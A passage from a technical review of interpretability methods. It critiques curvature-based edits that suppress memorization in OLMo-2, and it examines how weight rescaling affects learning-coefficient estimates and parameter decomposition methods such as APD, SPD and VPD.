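Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited 7B model on ordinary benchmarks. Relative to the original scores, it kept 95 to 106% on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74 to 86% on facts from memory, and 66 to 74% on math. Here are some of the individual scores:

| Task | Original | K-FAC | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
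| TriviaQA, with the relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

In math, the edit seems to damage mainly calculation. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual relations that probably appear often in training text, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% of its original level.

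Reporting scores as a percentage of the original can make some reasoning tasks look more robust than they are. On a yes-or-no navigation test, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.4%, which is 88% of the original. Since guessing would score about 50%, the model kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the result for Boolean expressions, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points, although a gain of that size on 250 questions could be noise.

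BSN did far less damage to arithmetic and remembered facts than K-FAC, so not every edit that suppresses recitation produces this pattern. But the benchmark tables don't include SVD. If an SVD edit with the same perplexity also spared logic and damaged arithmetic, the pattern wouldn't be specific to curvature. This is the most important missing comparison because SVD came so close to K-FAC in suppressing recitation.

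### Curvature directions need a second metric

It is tempting to think that the K-FAC edit replaces SVD's Euclidean metric with curvature, but the edit uses both. To find the direction $d$ with the highest curvature, we have to compare directions of equal length, or in other words maximize

$$\frac{d^\top H d}{d^\top M d},$$

where $H$ is the curvature matrix and $M$ is the metric that defines length. The solutions satisfy $Hd = \lambda Md$. Ordinary eigenvectors are the special case where $M$ is the identity, so they depend on the units of the stored weights.

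This is a practical problem in OLMo-2 because its MLPs have a symmetry. They are *gated*, meaning that each hidden unit multiplies a gate value by a second value, which the up-projection matrix computes. The down-projection matrix maps the product to the layer's output. Dividing a unit's up-projection weights by 3 and multiplying its down-projection weights by 3 therefore leaves the output unchanged.

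For example, a gated MLP might have two hidden units, two uncorrelated inputs that each have a mean square of 1, and an up-projection gradient factor of $G = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. Unit 1 then has 80% of the curvature, so a rule that keeps 60% of the curvature keeps unit 1's up-projection weights and deletes unit 2's. Rescaling unit 2 as above makes its gradient three times as large, so $G$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(4, 9)$. Unit 2 now has 69% of the curvature, and the same rule keeps its up-projection weights and deletes unit 1's.

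The two networks give the same output on every input before the edit, but the edit removes different units from them. If unit 1 supported logic and unit 2 supported recitation, one researcher would report that low-curvature weights hold memories and another would report that they hold logic.

SVD has the same problem. If the up-projection matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1.5)$, the rescaling changes it to $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$. The table shows which unit survives under four rules:

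| Rule | Original weights | Unit 2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SVD, keep one direction | Unit 2 | Unit 1 |
| K-FAC, keep 60% of curvature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| Curvature times squared weight, keep 60% | Unit 1 | Unit 1 |
| Curvature-weighted SVD, keep one direction | Unit 1 | Unit 1 |

The third rule comes from *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public reproduction project by omrifahn. It multiplies each entry's curvature by $C_{ij}^2$, which makes the score proportional to the predicted rise in loss from deleting that entry. Rescaling a unit changes the curvature and $C_{ij}^2$ in opposite ways, so the changes cancel. But if the gradients of different units are correlated, rescaling also rotates the eigenvectors of $G$, which can change the rule's answer. The project lists the original paper's numbers as targets but gives no results of its own.

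Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*, developed a version of the fourth rule to compress networks. They apply SVD to $L_G^\top W L_A$, where $G = L_GL_G^\top$ and $A = L_AL_A^\top$, and then convert the result back. Ordinary SVD is the case where both factors are the identity. If an invertible matrix $S$ rescales or mixes the outputs, $W$ becomes $SW$ and $L_G$ becomes $S^{-\top}L_G$, so the product is

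$$(S^{-\top}L_G)^\top\,SW\,L_A = L_G^\top W L_A.$$

The weighted SVD therefore deletes the same part of the function however we scale the hidden units. (The full method isn't invariant, because Chekalina and colleagues choose their factors by minimizing a Euclidean distance between matrices. K-FAC's own factors would avoid that problem.)

This rule finds the simpler matrix that should raise the average loss least, which may not be the best way to remove memorization. Chekalina and colleagues tested it for compression but didn't test its effect on recitation. The choice of factors also matters. In *Mind the Approximation*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) used weighted SVD to compress DeiT-B, an image classifier. One K-FAC variant matched the empirical Fisher matrix slightly better than another (cosine similarity of 0.13 against 0.12), but its compressed model was less accurate (67.0%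 against 75.9%).

### Are the trained scales arbitrary?

The scales of OLMo-2's units came from training rather than random rescaling, so they may be meaningful. Weight decay penalizes the ReLU model's setting $(10, 0.1)$ more than $(1, 1)$, and it likewise pushes the up- and down-projection weights of each OLMo-2 unit toward equal lengths. Curvature at that scale could be informative even though curvature at an arbitrary scale isn't.

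Some evidence from Merullo and colleagues fits this argument. They trained otherwise identical vision models with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6. The K-FAC directions tended to separate memorized from ordinary images more sharply at higher weight decay, with a big jump around 0.3. But weight decay also affects what a network learns and memorizes, so this doesn't show that the scales caused the sharper separation.

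Researchers could test this directly, without retraining, by taking the trained OLMo-2 model, multiplying each hidden unit's up-projection weights by a random factor between 1/3 and 3, and dividing its down-projection weights by the same factor. They wouldn't have to collect new K-FAC statistics, because the existing ones can be converted with a known formula. They could make the edit at the trained scales, at many random scales, and at scales that make each unit's up-projection and down-projection weight vectors equal in length. Adjusting the threshold to give every edited model the same perplexity would keep the comparison fair.

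If the edit works equally well at random scales, the rescaling problem matters little in practice. If it works much better at the trained scales, the reply is right, and the finding is about curvature relative to those scales. If the equal-length scales or the weighted SVD work best, researchers would have a rule that doesn't depend on how the weights were stored. Running the logic and arithmetic benchmarks on each version would show whether the task spectrum also persists.

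### Follow-ups in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the same idea using each layer's exact Fisher matrix instead of K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. Keeping about 45 of the top Fisher directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept.

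In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. The choice of reference distribution then mattered. When they computed the Fisher matrix for all layers from correctly labeled images only, the top directions favored the correct labels over the memorized ones. When they included the mislabeled images, this separation broke down, although it remained in some individual layers. Someone editing a language model usually can't filter out the memorized text first, but that text may make up much less than 10% of the sample.

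They also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. With only a few rules in the training data, the models eventually memorized those rules and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the top Fisher directions in the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit in any other layer made the models worse at both memorized and new rules.

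These results replicate the basic effect and show that it isn't an artifact of K-FAC, but the dependence on scale remains. ResNet-20 normalizes each channel after its convolution, so multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 3 and updating the normalization statistics leaves the outputs unchanged but divides that channel's Fisher entries by 9. Bernstein and colleagues ran controls with SVD and random directions, but published them only as curves in an appendix, without discussing how they compare.

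### Does the edit show how a model stores its abilities?

Goodfire's explainer says that large collections of memorized examples seem to fall in a common region of the curvature spectrum, wherever they are in the model. This claim is stronger than the claim that the edit suppresses recitation, and the evidence for it is weaker. Rescaling the hidden units can move a component from one end of the spectrum to the other without changing what the model does. The claim would need the qualifier "at the trained scales", and the rescaling test would then be evidence about it.

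The evidence for the averaging explanation is also mixed. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much each image contributed to each Fisher direction. As the explanation predicts, photographs dominated the top directions and noise images dominated the bottom ones. But correctly and incorrectly labeled photographs contributed in a constant ratio across the spectrum, even though the edit could treat them differently in the first layer.

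The explanation also assumes that different memories use mostly separate directions. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine most important directions for a single noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 76%, while accuracy on new photographs fell by less than one percentage point. So the noise images shared directions, which supports the idea of a common region for this kind of memory, but for a different reason than averaging suggests. By contrast, removing directions for a mislabeled photograph had almost no effect on other mislabeled photographs.

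Low curvature also doesn't mean that a component matters little or contains only memories. Suppose 1,000 components each have a curvature of 0.01 and a weight of 1. Setting them all to zero raises the loss by about 5, according to the second-order formula, but changing each by 0.01 raises it by only 0.0005. This helps explain how Ikram and colleagues could write facts into low-curvature directions with less than 1% average loss of ability, while deleting such directions seriously damaged arithmetic. Arithmetic may depend on memorized sums, as Merullo and colleagues suggest, or on a precise general method that few texts use, and they acknowledge that their results can't distinguish the two.

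A more direct test of storage would use networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Mayner used such networks in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated Goodfire experiment that kept a decomposition of the weights fixed and changed only the rule for grouping its pieces into mechanisms. Mayner had predicted that Fisher geometry would recover the known mechanisms better than grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs, but it recovered them worse. The experiment grouped pieces of weights rather than ranking them by curvature, so it doesn't contradict the memorization results, but it is a reason not to assume that curvature reveals a network's working parts.

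## Can mechanisms in weights be defined without choosing a metric?

Ranking weight directions by curvature, as in the memorization experiments, requires a metric to compare lengths in different directions. Some researchers try to avoid such rankings. They treat all weight settings that give the same outputs as equivalent, measure how much room the weights have to move without changing the outputs, or define a part of a network by what happens when it is removed.

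### Merging weights that compute the same function

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) argues that redundant weights hide a network's structure. *Degeneracy* here means that many weight settings implement the same function.

Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, give a simple example. Each head has a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, and only their product $W_OW_V$ affects the model's output. Replacing them with $MW_V$ and $W_OM^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, therefore doesn't change the output. If the model stores 768 numbers per position and the head has 128 dimensions, the two matrices have 196,608 weights in total. $M$ has 16,384 entries, so the weights can vary in 16,384 directions without changing the output, and at most 180,224 directions affect it.

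Other free directions depend on the data. Suppose a layer has three inputs and the third always equals the sum of the other two on the training data. Adding 5 to the weights on the first two inputs and subtracting 5 from the weight on the third then leaves the layer's output unchanged on that data. If the layer has four outputs, it has 12 weights, but only eight independent combinations of them affect its outputs on the training data. Adding an input that breaks the pattern would raise that number to 12.

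Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues also find free directions when the gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent, and when several ReLUs are active on the same examples. They propose describing a network in a form that doesn't change along these directions, and expect that form to have fewer interactions between its parts.

Counting the directions that are exactly free doesn't require a metric, because no change of units can turn zero curvature into nonzero curvature. But real networks have many directions that are only nearly free. If the third input differs from the sum by about 0.01, the same weight change moves the output by about 0.05. Whether that direction counts as free depends on a curvature threshold, and that threshold depends on the units of the weights.

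Roy and colleagues also treat equivalent weight settings as a single point, as Miyagawa does. Two settings are equivalent if a continuous path joins them and every network along it gives the same outputs on the training data. They measure the distance between two points by adding up the output-based metric along a path.

Measuring the distance between networks by their outputs on the training inputs removes the problem with the ReLU model $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, where $(a,c)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function. With a single training input of 1, the distance between these two settings is 0, and each is at distance 1 from a network that always outputs zero.

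However, merging the settings also removes the information about which weights do what. Suppose we want to raise the output by 0.1. The smallest Euclidean change at $(1,1)$ gets half of the increase from each weight, while the smallest one at $(10,0.1)$ gets 99.99% of it from $c$. Both changes lead to the same merged point, so we can't use the merged space to decide which layer should hold the change. Roy and colleagues give a related warning that the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) can differ between settings at distance zero, as it does between these two.

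### Measuring freedom by volume

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy by how quickly a region of low loss shrinks. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of it. The *local learning coefficient* is

$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon\to0}\,\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

If $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{k}$, then $\lambda = k$. For a loss of $w^2$, the region has width $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Each additional direction in which the loss is quadratic adds another $\tfrac12$, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. In these simple cases, $2\lambda$ is the number of weights that affect the loss.

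The learning coefficient also handles cases where the Hessian gives the wrong count of the weights that matter. For example, the linear model $f = acx$ with a target of 0 on the input 1 has zero loss whenever $a$ or $c$ is zero, so the best settings form a cross. At the center of the cross, the learning coefficient is $\tfrac12$, the same as for one ordinary weight, while the Hessian is zero, which would suggest that no weights matter.

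A smooth reparameterization with a smooth inverse can't change $\lambda$. It multiplies small volumes by $|\det J|$, where $J$ is its Jacobian, and near the minimum this factor stays between two positive constants. It can therefore change $V(\epsilon)$ by a bounded factor, but not the power of $\epsilon$. A smooth map without a smooth inverse can change $\lambda$. For example, $\psi = w^3$ is smooth and one-to-one, but it changes $\lambda$ for the loss $w^2$ from 0.5 to 1.5 because its inverse isn't smooth at zero.

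The same argument applies to the ReLU's scaling symmetry, which maps the neighborhood of $(1,1)$ smoothly onto that of $(10,0.1)$ without changing the loss. The learning coefficient is therefore the same at both points, but the Hessian's trace is not.

For interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues change the definition in two ways. They replace the training loss with a *behavioral loss*, the average squared difference from the original network's outputs, because two different functions can have the same training loss. They also use a finite $\epsilon$ instead of taking the limit, so that networks with nearly identical behavior count as the same. They call twice the resulting coefficient the *effective parameter count*.

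The answer can then depend on $\epsilon$. For the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with $c = 0.1$, the coefficient is close to $\tfrac14$ when $\epsilon$ is far above 0.0001 and close to $\tfrac12$ when it is far below. (The paper gives the threshold as $c^{1/4}$, but it should be $c^4$, the value of each term at $w = c$, where the two are equal.) Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of $\epsilon$ an open problem and suggest basing it on the question being asked, for example on how much models trained with different seeds vary.

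At a finite $\epsilon$, the effective parameter count is also no longer exactly invariant. For the loss $w^2$, the count is 1 at every $\epsilon$. If we describe the weight by $\psi = w + w^3$, which has a smooth inverse, the volume becomes $2(\epsilon^{1/2} + \epsilon^{3/2})$, and the count is 1.02 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 1.4 at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Volume requires less structure than a metric because it doesn't involve angles, but at a finite $\epsilon$ the count still depends on the coordinates.

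### What the estimators add

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues, who introduced the local learning coefficient in 2023, estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones, much as Bayesian influence functions do. The sampling favors weights with a low average loss, and the preference gets stronger as $n\beta$ grows, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is a temperature setting. A *localizing Gaussian* of strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near the trained weights. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss from the trained weights to the samples.

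The Gaussian is Euclidean, so the estimate isn't invariant even though $\lambda$ is. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the sampled contribution is roughly

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

Suppose the ReLU model has one training input of 1 with a target of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 100. The true coefficient is 0.5 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, but the estimates are 0.33 and 0.50 respectively, because the curvature is about 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second. With $n\beta = 10{,}000$, both estimates would be close to 0.5. The Gaussian therefore affects the estimates most when there is little data or the curvature is low.

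The sampler's step size has a similar effect. In the usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, each step follows the gradient and adds equal noise to every weight. With $n\beta = 100$, a step size of 0.0001 and a negligible Gaussian, a quadratic approximation gives estimates of 0.503 at $(1,1)$ and 0.667 at $(10,0.1)$. If the step size is four times as large, the first estimate rises only to 0.510, but the second diverges. Smaller steps reduce this error but require more computation.

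A learning coefficient is a single number, so it can measure how complicated a network is but can't identify its parts. Baker and colleagues introduced *susceptibilities* in *Structural Inference* (2025) to connect this kind of sampling to particular components. They vary the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and estimate how its average contribution to the loss would change if the data contained slightly more of some kind of text, such as computer code. Components with similar responses may do related jobs. The method takes its definition of a component from the architecture, and sampling near the trained weights again involves a Euclidean Gaussian and a step size.

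### Defining a part by removing it

*Parameter decomposition* tries to find the components themselves by writing the network's weights as a sum of parts that are each rarely needed. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing the part that stores it should affect answers about the sky but not other answers.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component $P_c$ is a full set of weights for the network, and training minimizes

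$$\Big\lVert\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{c\text{ active}}\ \sum_l\ \sum_m \sigma_{c,l,m}^{\,p}.$$

The first term makes the components add up to the original weights $\theta$. To compute the second, APD multiplies each component by the gradient of the outputs to estimate its importance on input $x$. It adds up the $k$ most important components to get $\kappa(x)$, runs the network with only those weights, and measures the difference $D$ from the original output. The third term penalizes complicated components. The $\sigma_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$, and with $p$ below 1 their sum is a smooth substitute for the matrix's rank.

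Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses five inputs, of which few are active at a time, into two hidden units and reconstructs them. Its 2-by-5 weight matrix has one column per input, and only the columns for the active inputs matter. The singular value decomposition can split this matrix into at most two parts. APD found all five columns, though about 11% too short.

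In another network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so each neuron has to help compute several of them. APD again found a component for each function, including when the neurons were spread over two layers.

APD needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the network. It is also sensitive to $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems with a method called SPD. SPD splits each weight matrix into *rank-one subcomponents*, each of which reads one direction of the layer's input and writes one direction of its output. Several subcomponents can later form a larger component.

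SPD replaces the gradient estimate with a learned prediction. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a *causal importance* $g$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1 and trains the resulting network to match the original output. This leaves a subcomponent unchanged if $g = 1$ and can shrink it by any fraction if $g = 0$. A penalty on $g$ encourages SPD to treat as many subcomponents as possible as removable.

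| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs through two hidden units | Five columns, 11% too short | Five columns, within 1% of the right length |
| The same, with an identity matrix between the layers | Failed | Five columns, plus two subcomponents for the identity |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons | Split the output matrix into about 100 parts | Treated the output matrix as one part of rank 50 |
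| 102 functions on 51 neurons in three layers | Struggled with more than two layers | Found the expected parts |

The two methods give different results for the output matrix in the third row. The original APD paper presented its 100 parts as a success, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey now consider that split an error caused by a bad choice of $k$. Because they were originally unsure which answer was right, their correction shows how much "ground truth" in these toy networks can depend on the researchers' expectations.

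### Adversarial removals

If a decomposition of a model's weights is correct, removing any combination of its unneeded parts should leave the output unchanged. Removing them all at once is too weak a test. Suppose a model computes $y = 2x$ and someone splits its weight into 2, 5 and −5. Removing 5 and −5 together changes nothing, so the remaining part seems to explain the model. But removing only −5 gives $y = 7x$.

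Random removals can miss such combinations when there are many parts. If 10,000 parts each move an output by 0.001, half of them up and half down, random removals usually change the output by about 0.03, but removing only the parts that push it up changes it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a search for the most damaging removals in adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The objective keeps SPD's random removals and its penalty on importance. It also penalizes the leftover weights, which are the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD stores these weights as an extra part, so that all the parts always add up exactly to the original matrix, and treats that part as removable on every input.

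A further penalty discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. Each use costs more if the subcomponent is used often, according to the formula

$$|g|^p\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum|g|^p\Big),$$

where the sum runs over every position in the batch. One subcomponent with $g=1$ at 100 positions has a total cost of about 666. Two subcomponents that each handle 50 of those positions cost about 567 together, so splitting them is cheaper. Without the logarithm, both options would cost 100.

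Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 remained in use. On average, about 205 had nonzero importance at each position in a text.

Removing particular subcomponents had recognizable effects. In one example, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model gave more probability to other closing marks.

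### Testing the objectives with a rescaling

This language model's MLP layers use the GELU nonlinearity, so they don't have the ReLU's scaling symmetry. But the attention heads still have the freedom described earlier. We can multiply a value matrix by 10, divide the matching output matrix by 10, and convert every component in the same way. The table shows which terms change.

| Term | Method | Does the rescaling change it? |
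|---|---|---|
| Gradient times component | APD | No |
| Output after removing parts | APD, SPD, VPD | No |
| Rank-one constraint | SPD, VPD | No |
| Penalty on causal importance | SPD, VPD | No |
| Penalty on frequent use | VPD | No |
| Squared error in the summed weights | APD, SPD | Yes, unless it is zero |
| Squared size of the leftover weights | VPD | Yes, unless it is zero |
| Penalty on singular values | APD | Yes |

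The removal terms stay the same because each part has a single multiplier. If the value matrix is $W_V = P_1 + P_2$, halving $P_2$ and then multiplying the whole matrix by 10 gives the same result as doing these steps in the reverse order. The output matrix cancels the factor of 10 in either case.

Rescaling the weight matrices can change which component looks simpler under APD's singular-value penalty. Suppose component X has singular values of 1 and 1 in the value matrix and 1 in the output matrix, while Y has 1 in the value matrix and 1 and 1 in the output matrix. With $p = \tfrac12$, both have a penalty of 3. Multiplying the value matrix by 4 and dividing the output matrix by 4 raises X's penalty to 4.5 and leaves Y's at 3. The opposite rescaling makes X's penalty lower than Y's. A penalty on true rank would avoid this problem, because both components have a total rank of 3 under either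 rescaling.

(In its experiments with 100 functions, APD also matched some of the original network's hidden activations. That comparison depends on the units of those activations too.)

The squared errors cause a milder problem. Originally, an error of 0.1 in either a value weight or an output weight contributes a squared error of 0.01. If we multiply the value matrix by 10 and divide the output matrix by 10, the two errors become 1 and 0.01, and their squares become 1 and 0.0001, even though their effect on the model hasn't changed. This matters less in VPD than in APD, because VPD also tests what happens when it removes the leftover weights.

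VPD's main objective is therefore nearly independent of how the heads' weights are scaled, but its training procedure depends on the scaling because gradient descent adjusts each subcomponent's read and write directions in steps that change with the units. This wouldn't matter if the objective had one best solution and training always found it, but solutions aren't always unique. For example, SPD found two subcomponents for the identity matrix, but many other pairs add up to the same matrix, so only the sum has a clear meaning.

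How researchers measure a subcomponent's activity can also reintroduce a dependence on scale. Besides causal importance, Bushnaq and colleagues use the amount a subcomponent reads from the input, multiplied by the Euclidean length of its write direction. If two subcomponents write to different dimensions of a value matrix, rescaling the first one's dimension by 10 can make it look ten times as active as the second without changing the causal importance of either.

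### Removal needs a zero and a list of layers

Parameter decomposition is less robust to nonlinear changes of parameters than to linear ones such as rescaling. Suppose a model has a weight of 8, which we split into 6 and 2. Removing both parts leaves a weight of 0. If we instead write the weight as $2^\psi$, then $\psi = 3$, which we might split into 1 and 2. Removing both parts leaves $\psi = 0$, but the weight is then 1 and the model still passes its input through.

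Removal therefore requires a way to add weights and a setting that counts as zero. This is a weaker assumption than a metric because it doesn't require lengths or angles, but it is still an assumption about coordinates. Braun and colleagues call their version the assumption of parameter linearity. It holds approximately in their toy networks and in some theoretical constructions, and they regard whether it holds in real networks as an empirical question. Stored weights have a natural zero in one sense, because a matrix of zeros maps every input to zero.

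The methods' results also depend on how a network divides its computation into matrices. The toy network with the added identity matrix computes the same function as the one without it, but SPD finds seven subcomponents instead of five, and the extra two are needed on almost every input. A head that reads one direction and writes another needs two subcomponents if the model stores $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately, but only one if it stores their product.

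Braun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They want a method unaffected by changes of parameterization that preserve the underlying algorithm, but APD measures simplicity by summing ranks across layers. A computation spread over two layers can therefore seem more complicated than the same computation in one layer. SPD and VPD reduce the computation required by working on one matrix at a time, which arguably makes the results depend even more on the parameterization.

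VPD partly compensates by grouping subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions in the text. This rule doesn't use a metric on the weights, and it resembles the rule that recovered known mechanisms better than Fisher geometry did in Mayner's experiment. However, VPD's rule can't group subcomponents that perform one function together at different positions, as the query and key parts of an attention head may do. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because most individual subcomponents were already interpretable.

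### How much removal should a decomposition survive?

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says that if VPD's subcomponents are simple and rarely needed, add up to the original network, and still behave like it, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure." The full results support a more cautious claim, because the last condition holds only partly.

The original model's loss on held-out text was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random removals and to 2.94 with only the subcomponents that had nonzero importance. The increase to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training.

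Adversarial removals did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the model's behavior drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may not be desirable. A network can contain thousands of tiny interactions that normally cancel, and a long enough search can find removals that make them add up instead, as in the example with 10,000 parts. If the decomposition had to be robust to every such search, nearly everything might have to count as important. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals researchers would realistically make.

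This is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to edit a model, but it makes the definition of a mechanism depend on its intended use. Researchers have to choose the inputs, the allowed removals and how much the output may change. These choices partly replace a metric. They are easier to interpret than a distance between stored weights, because each describes something a person could do to the network and observe.

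Editing provides a test of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, so that the model completed them as surprised faces. The edit worked without any training, but a conventional fine-tuning method, trained on 947 examples, better balanced the desired change against side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents. The experiment shows that at least one subcomponent has a usable role, but not that the other 9,971 are the network's natural parts.

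Simplicity is the least settled part of the definition. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and that rank and frequency of use are only substitutes. Braun and colleagues speculate that a version of the learning coefficient restricted to particular weights could replace rank. Such a measure might treat a computation the same whether it occupied one layer or two. But researchers would have to estimate the coefficient for every candidate part, and current estimators would reintroduce the Euclidean Gaussian and the step size.
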